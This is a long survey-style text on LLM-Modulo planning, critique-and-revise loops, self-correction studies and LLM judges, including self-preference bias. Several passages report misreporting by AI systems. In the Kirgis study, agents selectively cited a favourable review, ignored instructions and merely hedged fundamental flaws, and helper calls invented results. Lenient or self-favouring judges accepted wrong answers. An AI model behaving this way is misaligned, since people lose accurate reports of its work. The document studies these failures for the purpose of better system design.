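Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed that the language model suggest plans and outside verifiers decide whether to accept them. A group of critics examines each plan. Hard critics are programs that check correctness, such as VAL, a simulator or a calculation of whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style or user preferences, and these can be language models. A controller gathers the objections into a new prompt,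 and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

The language model also translates plans into the formats that the critics need, helps users fill gaps in a request, and helps experts write the domain model, the formal description of actions, preconditions and effects that a program like VAL uses. People work outside the inner loop. An expert approves the domain model once for each domain, and the user helps complete the specification once for each problem.

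The argument for outside verifiers doesn't depend on the premise that models can neither plan nor verify, which has not held up. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, and a system whose hard critics are sound is also sound, however unreliable the model is. In Mystery Blocksworld, LLM-Modulo solved only about 10% of the problems, but every plan it returned was valid according to VAL. When no candidate passes, the loop returns nothing, so a builder can tell that it failed.

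This design is not always more accurate than prompting alone. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a prompting method that matched or beat LLM-Modulo on Blocksworld, Logistics (a package-delivery puzzle) and two other tasks without any outside verifier. However, the method gives users no way to tell which plans are wrong. Checking the finished plans with VAL would identify the wrong ones with little extra work, so the two approaches are compatible.

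A task has an exact verifier when someone has fully specified what counts as correct and a program can check it. This covers formal planning, arithmetic, graph colouring and many scheduling problems. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) uses a program to check whether a plan works and whether it is as short as possible, with up to five rounds of revision. Many practical tasks have only partial verifiers. A program can check exactly whether a trip stays within budget, but it needs a stand-in rule for whether the attractions are varied enough. Essays have no agreed definition of correctness for a program to apply.

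Ordinary software falls in between. A test runner is an outside program that reports exactly whether the code passes, but someone or something has to supply the expected values in the tests. Suppose the billing planner had written a test for every month. Working from its own specification, it would have put 31.00 euros for January and 28.00 for February, and the code would have passed all twelve tests. This would show that the code matches the planner's reading of the request, but it would provide no evidence that the reading is right. More tests from the same source would make the result look more convincing without adding that evidence.

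Formal methods do not remove this problem. Ramani and colleagues also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model and a goal, which a separate program then checked. At 95.9%, this was less accurate than asking GPT-5 directly, even after they left out the 6.9% of cases that gave no usable result. Some of the formal models passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. *SokoBench* (2026) reduces the risk by giving the language model a domain description that people wrote and checked, so the model describes only the particular puzzle. A parser checks that the description is well formed, and a conventional planner solves the puzzle. The model could still put a box on the wrong square, and the planner would then solve the wrong puzzle.

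The tests are an outside check only if their expected values come from a source that does not depend on the plan, such as past invoices. A fresh call that reads only the request would also work, but less reliably. The easiest solution is often to have the planner work out a few examples and ask the customer to confirm them, since few customers would approve a 31-euro bill for a 30-euro subscription.

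### Where errors start in a pipeline

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic on 673 multiple-choice questions from AGIEval (school and university exams), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic). The "plan" was a first answer, which the later roles could keep or change. Barrak compared each role's answer with the correct one to see where errors entered and where a later role fixed them.

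Barrak concluded that most failures begin with the planner. This conclusion follows partly from the method of assigning blame, which counts every question that all three roles got wrong as the planner's failure, even if the question was simply hard. The planner's error rates are still useful to compare with the results of pipelines in which one model filled all three roles, and the table shows both.

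| Model | Questions | Wrong when answering alone | Wrong first answers as planner | Wrong final answers, same model in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AGIEval | 56.3% | 40.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | PythonIO | 30.7% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | LogiQA | 32.5% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AGIEval | 41.8% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PythonIO | 46.5% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LogiQA | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
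| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AGIEval | 7.6% | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PythonIO | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LogiQA | 15.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

In eight of the nine rows, the final error rate is within about three points of the planner's. The executor and critic, which ran on the planner's weights and read its answer, removed few of its errors. The exception is GPT-4o on AGIEval, where the error rate fell by nearly half. Small differences between the last two columns mean little, because the planner figures include runs in which other models filled the later roles.

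Barrak also compared a simple pipeline, which only passes each answer to the next stage, with an "accountable" one that validates every stage's output, passes it on in a fixed format and keeps a record. With Claude in every role, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.4% in the simple pipeline to 97.6% in the accountable one. With GPT-4o in every role, accuracy on AGIEval rose from 57.4% to 77.2%. On LogiQA, no combination of models gained more than 3.8 points. Barrak credits the structured handoff for the gains.

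The largest improvement was on PythonIO, where Claude answered only 53.5% of the questions correctly when working alone. In the accountable pipelines, its first answers as planner were already about 96% correct, before any handoff. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something that changed in the first call, perhaps its instructions or the required answer format.

A structured record still helps a builder see which role introduced an error and which one let it pass. Barrak estimates that the accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, they answered at most about one more question per hundred correctly than Gemini alone.

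## Critic: finding faults and revising

In the billing task, the critic noticed that the code lost a day, and the planner corrected it. In other cases, the critic may miss a fault or report one that does not exist, and the planner may ignore a correct comment or break something that was right.

### The loop and its stopping rule

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a loop in which one model writes, criticises and revises, with a different prompt for each job. Let *x* be the request, *yₜ* the draft after *t* revisions and *fₜ* the comments on that draft.

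1. The model reads *x* and writes a first draft, *y*₀.
2. A critic call reads *x* and the current draft *yₜ*, and writes comments *fₜ*.
3. If the comments report nothing left to fix, or *t* has reached its limit, the program returns *yₜ* and stops.
4. Otherwise, a reviser call reads *x* and all the drafts and comments so far, and writes *yₜ*₊₁. The program goes back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues set the limit at four rounds. The critic could end the loop earlier, for instance by giving a high enough score. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also mentions stopping when the quality of the drafts levels off.

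The loop decides whether to stop after each round of criticism, so the critic has reviewed every draft the loop returns. But if the loop runs out of rounds, it can return a draft in which the critic has just found faults. The LLM-Modulo planner returns nothing in that situation. A critique loop should at least return the outstanding comments with the draft, so the user can tell that the work is unfinished.

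In this loop, only the reviser sees the earlier drafts and the critic's earlier comments, so that it can avoid repeating mistakes. This keeps old arguments out of the critic's context, but the critic may ask in round three for something it objected to in round one.

### Choices in designing the critic

A builder first has to decide how specific the critic's comments should be. Madaan and colleagues compared comments that point to a particular phrase or line and propose a concrete change with general ones such as "improve the efficiency of the code". When the task was to make programs faster, ChatGPT's first drafts succeeded for 23.9% of the programs. Revising without comments raised this to 24.8%, with general comments to 26.0% and with specific comments to 27.5%. The difference was larger when the task was to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, where revisions scored 43.2 with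 specific comments, 31.2 with general ones and 0 with none.

A checklist prescribes more, because the critic has to answer every question on it. The Blocksworld critic that had to look up each action's preconditions was following a strict checklist, and most of the critic's benefit disappeared without that instruction. A critic may miss whatever the checklist's author left out. A checklist for the billing code might cover joining dates, leaving dates and rounding but omit the length of the month. Ending with an open question, such as "What else could make a bill wrong?", adds little work and gives the critic a chance to raise the omitted issue.

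The critic can report one fault at a time or all of them at once. Reporting one fault per round makes it easy to see whether the revision fixed it. A full list takes fewer rounds, but the reviser has to decide which faults matter most, and one repair can undo another. Madaan and colleagues found that when a model revised acronyms it had invented, a revision could improve one quality and worsen another. They had the critic score each quality separately and used the scores to choose among the drafts instead of automatically taking the last one.

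The critic's comments also have to be checked. In Self-Refine, the reviser receives every comment, and no other call reviews them. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve the work. The critic had proposed an unsuitable repair in 61% of them and misplaced the fault in 33%, while the reviser had mishandled a good comment in only 6%. They also read 35 successful cases, and in a third of these the reviser had improved the work even though the comments were partly wrong.

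A builder can let the reviser reject a comment if it gives a reason, pass disputed comments to a person, or require comments that a program can test. For example, "A customer who joins on 16 April gets a bill for 14 days" is a claim about what the code does, so running the code confirms or refutes it before the reviser changes anything. The test doesn't show whether the bill should cover 15 days, because that depends on the request.

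### What kind of feedback the early systems had

In Self-Refine, the model was the only source of feedback. Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. For example, GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. But on school mathematics, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than 5 points when the model received outside information on whether its current answer was wrong.

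*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), works over repeated attempts. An actor call tries the task, an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, and after a failure a third call writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor then starts again with up to three of these reflections in its context. The model writes the reflections, but the verdict that triggers them often came from elsewhere:

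- In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a simple rule called for a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken over 30 actions. With this rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks. Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the evaluator.
- On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether they matched.
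- On programming tasks, the model ran unit tests that it had written itself, which could share a misreading of the request with the code.

On HotpotQA, the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall. In ordinary use no one has the correct answers, so a critic has to review right and wrong answers alike.

### Right answers spoiled and wrong answers repaired

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much that protection had contributed. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The test questions included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA,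 a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Correct label decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the labels, every gain became a loss. Even with labels, some of the gains did not require self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options would correct half of them within two guesses. That alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

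The arithmetic explains why a critic can do harm. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the loop repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *r* − *p* · *d*

Revision helps only if (1 − *p*) · *r* is larger than *p* · *d*. If a program stops revising once an answer matches the correct label, *d* is zero and so is the loss, *p* · *d*. The table below applies the same loop, with *r* = 20% and *d* = 4%, to 1,000 answers from three makers.

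| Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80 | 24 | 656 |
| 800 | 40 | 32 | 808 |
| 950 | 10 | 38 | 922 |

The critique-and-revise loop is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still makes the best model less accurate, because that model has few wrong answers to correct. The gains and losses cancel out when the model's initial accuracy is about 83%, or five right answers for every wrong one. GPT-4 was well above that level on GSM8K. When Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 questions, it got 191 right at first and 178 after revising, so it must have spoiled at least 13 correct answers.

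The wording of the critic's instruction affects *d*. The instruction for GPT-3.5 was to review the previous answer and find problems with it, which presupposes that there are problems. Huang and colleagues suggested that such a prompt pushes the model towards another option on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant. They tried three other wordings on the newer GPT-4-Turbo. With the mildest, an instruction to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why, accuracy fell by only half a point on each test after two rounds, or one answer in 200.

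Huang and colleagues found a different problem with one of Self-Refine's largest gains. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear, and the critic then pointed out the missing ones. With the requirement stated in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words in one attempt, compared with 67.0% after the original loop. Adding the loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%. A comparison is therefore fair only if the maker's prompt includes all the task information given to the critic.

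### Conditions for success

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to research published up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They checked whether each experiment started from the best first answer the model could give with the same information, and whether it avoided using correct answers that would not be available in practice. They found no major study that met both conditions and showed a prompted model improving its own answers on general tasks.

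They did identify conditions under which self-correction works:

- Checking is much easier than producing the answer. A list of politicians born in New York is an example, because the critic can take the names one at a time and ask where each person was born.
- A reliable outside source, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, supplies the feedback.
- The developer has trained the model to criticise or revise, usually on a large set of examples (often more than 100,000).

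If only the critic can use the search engine, the system may improve simply because the first answer was written without it. Giving the maker the search engine might work as well with fewer calls.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, since models could generally revise well when the comments were reliable. Their first condition also fits Gemini 1.5 Pro's later success in criticising its own Blocksworld plans, because checking a plan's steps against written rules is easier than finding the plan. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad a description of what models can do now, but the paper's warning about correct labels applies to any new test.

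### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know better, or it may know better and not use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the wrong text stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, it stood in the user's message. Tsui counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer and defined

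blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions, and the models often missed even the trivial ones.

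Tsui traced the cause to the examples that developers use to train models to answer questions. In five widely used collections, the typical example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" that marks a change of mind, because people prefer to write and reward clean answers. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such markers in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics and most of the tests were. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

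Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, and many were ones the model would not have made itself, so the figure does not estimate how many errors a model overlooks in use. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, in which case moving the text would not help. Tsui also did not instruct the models to check anything in either condition. A critic call that receives the work in a new message, with instructions to find faults, already avoids much of the problem.

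Reasoning models from 2025 showed little or no blind spot on average, and some recovered slightly better from errors in their own replies. Exceptions included a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning text, which still had a blind spot of 49% on the easiest questions. The blind spot also returns when a builder switches reasoning off to save money. After an inserted error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 89.4% of cases with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the figure to 79.3%. These results do not establish whether models released in 2026 have the blind spot, and repeating the test on them can be difficult because users of most closed models cannot write the beginning of the model's reply.

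### Seeing a fault and acting on it

The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers in which the critic identifies the fault, multiplied by the share of those answers that the reviser then corrects. If the critic finds 60% of the faults and the reviser corrects a third of those, *r* is 20%. With the same reviser, a critic that found every fault would raise *r* only to 33%. To see whether the critic or the reviser is the weaker step, a tester can give the reviser comments known to be true and count the repairs.

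In a much larger task, the weakness seems to have been in acting on the comments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when a tabular model's input data has changed in character. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper fit for a leading conference, and could call a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The original papers' researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

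The agents' own reviewer had never accepted either paper in at least fifteen rounds of revision. It had also raised many of the faults the researchers later named. One researcher complained that the five main traits in the personas study looked hand-picked, and the reviewer had already called them hand-picked. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work. Both the researcher and the reviewer objected that this did not follow.

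The agents ran extra experiments in response to the reviews, and one of these overturned a paper's main claim, which the agent then gave up. But when a comment concerned the foundations of the study, they mostly narrowed the claim or added a caveat. The agent working on the tables question ruled out all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a new one, though it had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

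Kirgis and colleagues suggest that poor prioritization was part of the problem. The most damaging faults appeared in the reviews among many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The verdict was also too mild, usually "weak reject" for papers that the researchers rejected outright. When an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports, even though their other reviewers disagreed.

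The study does not show that the reviewer was a good judge. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The actual reviewer's false-reject rate is unknown, although the overlap in specific criticisms suggests that it was not rejecting papers indiscriminately. The sample was only two papers, and the researchers who graded them knew that an AI system had written them. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged them to keep polishing. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the tables question had much the same result, and its reviewer also kept rejecting the drafts.

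The same agents handled narrower faults well. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper call had invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been told to double-check such reports, and it caught all five before the final draft. It is obvious how to fix a false number, but responding to a criticism like "the evidence is too narrow" may mean discarding days of work and thinking of something better. The 2024 view that feedback is the bottleneck came largely from short tasks, where a correct comment often nearly gives the answer.

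A builder can have the surrounding program restart the task instead of leaving that decision to the agent. The critic would mark each fault as repairable or fatal to the approach, and the program would send the task back to the planner when the same fatal fault appeared in two reviews in a row. The new planner call would receive the fault but not the failed draft. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their agents could already start helper calls with a clean context but rarely used them to start over. The agents also ignored written instructions about how long to explore before settling on an approach, which is a reason to put the rule in the program rather than the prompt.

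## Evaluator: scoring and choosing among the model's own answers

An evaluator decides which answer the user receives, while a critic's comments lead to another draft. In the billing task, the evaluator accepted the faulty code. An evaluator is useful only if it tends to score right answers above wrong ones.

### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is to score one answer at a time. The evaluator can write a number, or the program can ask whether the answer is correct and use the model's probability for the word "Correct" as the score. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried both on open models including Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1. Verdicts with written reasons were more reliable than probabilities. But on a scale from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10, so a threshold of 8 may reject very few answers.

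In a comparison, the evaluator reads two answers and names the better one. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the two runs picked different winners. A comparison can't show whether either answer is good enough. If two versions of the billing code both wrongly charged 31 euros for January, the evaluator could still name one of them the better.

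Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, or the winner of a knockout tournament. With eight answers, a tournament takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. Song and colleagues found that later rounds of a tournament generally added less than earlier ones. In their explanation, the wrong answers that survive are increasingly the ones the checker wrongly favours.

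The last procedure is to reject and resample, where the program draws new answers until one passes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a share *p* of its samples, and the evaluator accepts a share *h* of the right answers and a share *m* of the wrong ones. Then

accuracy of accepted answers = *p* · *h* / (*p* · *h* + (1 − *p*) · *m*)

If *p* is 60%, *h* is 90% and *m* is 60%, the accepted answers are right 69% of the time. Halving *m* to 30% raises this to 82%. If *h* and *m* are equal, accuracy stays at 60%, and making the evaluator stricter only increases the number of samples the program needs.

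### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues call the improvement from such filtering the generation-verification gap. Let *J*(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f*, and let checker *g* give every answer a score. A weight function *w* turns each score into a weight, for example 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The reweighted model *f*[*w*] produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. The gap is the gain in accuracy:

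gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*]) − *J*(*f*)

When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from using its own scores. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of the model's five answers give the correct $10, an accuracy of 60%. The checker accepts two of the three correct answers and one wrong one. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore 66.7%, and the gap is 6.7 points.

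A large gap is therefore good, although the name may suggest a shortfall. A gap of zero means the scores do not help pick out right answers. Very accurate models have little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also divide each question's gain by the largest gain possible. In the babysitting example, the checker's gain was a sixth of the 40 points available.

They drew 128 answers to each question and checked each answer once. The smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the checking methods, even though they could solve some of the problems. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

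Changing the instructions also changed which answers a model accepted. For a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion weights, the verdicts from three ways of asking correlated at only 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed every filter improved accuracy further, as long as each filter helped on its own. Song and colleagues sampled each verdict only once, so some of the disagreement may have been random, and asking twice in the same words might also have improved accuracy.

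### Sudoku and trivia

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle may take a long search but checking a filled-in grid only means looking for repeated digits. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, solved 8.8% of them in a single attempt, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17.0 points.

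Filtering helps less on trivia questions, because a model that doesn't know who won a race also can't tell whether a proposed name is right. The same Qwen model correctly answered 41.5% of 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and filtering added at most 0.3 percentage points.

The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing on Sudoku either. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data includes plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudoku grids. More generally, the claim that checking is easier than solving comes from the theory of computation. Stechly and colleagues caution that it need not apply to a language model to the extent that the model retrieves familiar patterns instead of carrying out a procedure.

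Checking an answer is no easier than producing it if the model checks by solving the problem again. *S²R*, a 2025 paper on training models to correct themselves, found that models asked to verify an answer tended to do this and compare the results. If a model repeats its mistake, the matching answers look like confirmation. For part of its training data, *S²R* therefore used prompts that told models to verify answers without solving the problem again.

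The billing task contained both kinds of fault. Anyone can find the missing day by counting from 16 to 30 April. The evaluator can find the thirty-day month only with a correct interpretation of what the customer means by a monthly price, which the planner also needed.

### The Self-Verification Cliff

A model may produce a right answer but fail to choose it. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain measured this on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers that a program can grade exactly. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then chose one itself.

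At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight solutions was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), and the model chose a correct solution on 36 (41.9%). Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling. If that gain is measured from the accuracy of a single random solution, that accuracy must have been about 35%. Choosing among eight solutions would then have added about 7 points, and a perfect checker could have added another 13. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain.

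Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, did not close the gap. Jain attributes this to the variety of answers these problems produce. If eight solutions give 113 three times, the correct 204 twice and three other numbers once each, the vote returns 113. An evaluator that recognised a sound derivation could choose 204, even if only one solution reached it.

The model that was better at producing correct solutions also had the larger gap between solutions found and solutions chosen. This may be because a stronger model reaches correct answers on harder problems, where they appear only once or twice among plausible wrong ones. But two models are too few to show that the gap generally grows with ability. The effects are also small, since replacing the checker with a model from another family changed the outcome on only two or three problems.

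### Does a model prefer its own answers?

Self-preference could make such choices worse when the candidates come from several models. The simplest measure of it is how often a judge model picks its own answer over another model's. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this on news summaries. Chen and colleagues describe the study's main finding as a linear correlation between how well a model recognised its own text and how strongly it preferred that text.

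The correlation suggests that models favour text because they recognise it as theirs, but familiarity could also explain it. A judge assigns higher probability to text that resembles what it would have written, and may score such text higher without identifying its author. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues to support the name "familiarity bias", because the preference persists even when a different model judges the text. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name would not remove the preference.

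A strong model may pick its own answers simply because they are better. Counting how often each model picks its own answers would then make the most capable model look the most biased.

Two measures of a model's bias toward its own answers compare different judgements of the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts a reference judgement of the answer's quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank from outside judges. If the model ranks its answer first and the outside judges rank it third on average, the bias is two ranks. Both measures depend on the reference judges, which may make mistakes or favour familiar text themselves.

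Tasks with known answers avoid that problem. Chen and colleagues used 11 models as judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual knowledge and code. They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Models that answered more questions correctly were more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer in such a pair, that answer was right 96.6% of the time.

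But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer to a mathematics question was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. On factual questions, it did so in 73% of cases. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to choose the ones they did give, especially on these two tasks.

These results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs, each containing its own answer and another, with exactly one of the two correct. Its own answer is correct in 90 pairs, and it picks that answer in 88 of them. In the other 10 pairs, it picks its own wrong answer 8 times. It is therefore right in 88 of the 96 cases where it picks its own answer, or 92%, yet it misses 80% of its own errors. A builder can use the 92% to decide how far to trust the judge when it picks its own answer, but the 80% matters more if the judge is there to catch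 the model's mistakes.

### Other models' wrong answers as a control

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favoring itself, because it might have chosen any model's wrong answer to that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to choose again. When answers couldn't be marked right or wrong, they used replacements that other models had rated as worse. The judge shows self-preference only to the extent that it favors its own answer more than it favors the replacement.

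Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and in about half of the experiments the rest was not statistically significant. The table gives some of their results. The third column is the judge's average probability of voting for its own wrong or inferior answer, so it can't be compared directly with the shares of verdicts that Chen and colleagues counted.

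| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over vote for other models' worse answers | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |
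| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 46.8% | −22.2 points | 114 |

The last two rows cover the kind of experiment that made self-preference well known. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less likely to vote for an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgement. On other tasks, some self-preference remained after the control, mainly in the larger models.

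The substituted answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main analysis, though less precise.

The two papers also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning worked best. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference. Perhaps reasoning makes a judge less likely to accept wrong answers, whoever wrote them. That would still be useful, but it would improve the results on Chen and colleagues' measure without changing those on Roytburg and colleagues' measure.

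The small remaining effect contrasts with the medical-image experiment by Jin and colleagues, where all six models were much more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. The two studies used different tasks, models and forms of check. Jin's checkers accepted or rejected a single answer, whereas Roytburg's judges also saw a better answer beside the wrong one. A judge that would have made the same mistake on its own may still recognise the correct answer when it sees it.

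A builder's system often contains only one model's answers, so the evaluator can't be unfair to another model. The builder then needs to know how often the evaluator accepts wrong answers, and subtracting the control does not reduce that rate. In the first row of the table, the judge gave about 34% of its vote to other models' wrong answers even when a right one was available.

### Splitting one judge into four roles

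*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) proposes dividing the evaluator into roles. It describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that a judge scores highest. Wahi's judges reviewed contracts and code, and they were too lenient on code. One gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service whose memory use would grow until it crashed, while a human expert gave it 1. Another gave 4 to a library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error. It described the error handling as defensive, treating a fault as a strength.

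Wahi tried to fix this by rewriting the scoring instructions. Over four rounds, exact agreement with the reference scores for 54 code directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the next round, Wahi kept the wording of the criteria but had the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. When the score comes first, the model may choose a number and then write reasons to fit it.

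The improvement is five more directories than in the round before, or three more than at the start, and each round was run once. A model had also produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories, after calibration against human scores on the other 15. Writing reasons first takes little extra work and is worth trying, but this result is weak evidence for how much it helps.

Wahi argues that a single judge collects facts, argues for the work, argues against it and decides, all in one pass, and tends towards the favourable view. The proposed design gives each job to a separate call:

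- An examiner lists facts about the code, such as which resources it releases and which errors it discards, without judging quality.
- An advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
- A challenger argues for a lower score and must apply fixed limits. A confirmed critical memory leak, for instance, caps robustness at 2.
- An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's list, weighs both arguments, and gives reasons before scores.

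Wahi has not tested this design on the 54 directories and does not claim that it works better. Wahi also warns that debate can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate.

Score limits may also fail to help, since two of Wahi's unsuccessful rewrites had already added limits for particular leaks to the single judge's instructions. The limits might work better if ordinary code applied them after a confirmed finding, because the judge could not then overlook them. The examiner's list could become a new source of shared errors, because the adjudicator uses it to check the challenger. If the examiner omits a discarded error, the challenger's correct objection may look unsupported.

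Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking procedure that divided the work in a similar way, and a single call to the same model also made most of the procedure's errors. A fair test of Wahi's design would therefore compare it with a single judge that writes its reasons first and works under the same limits.

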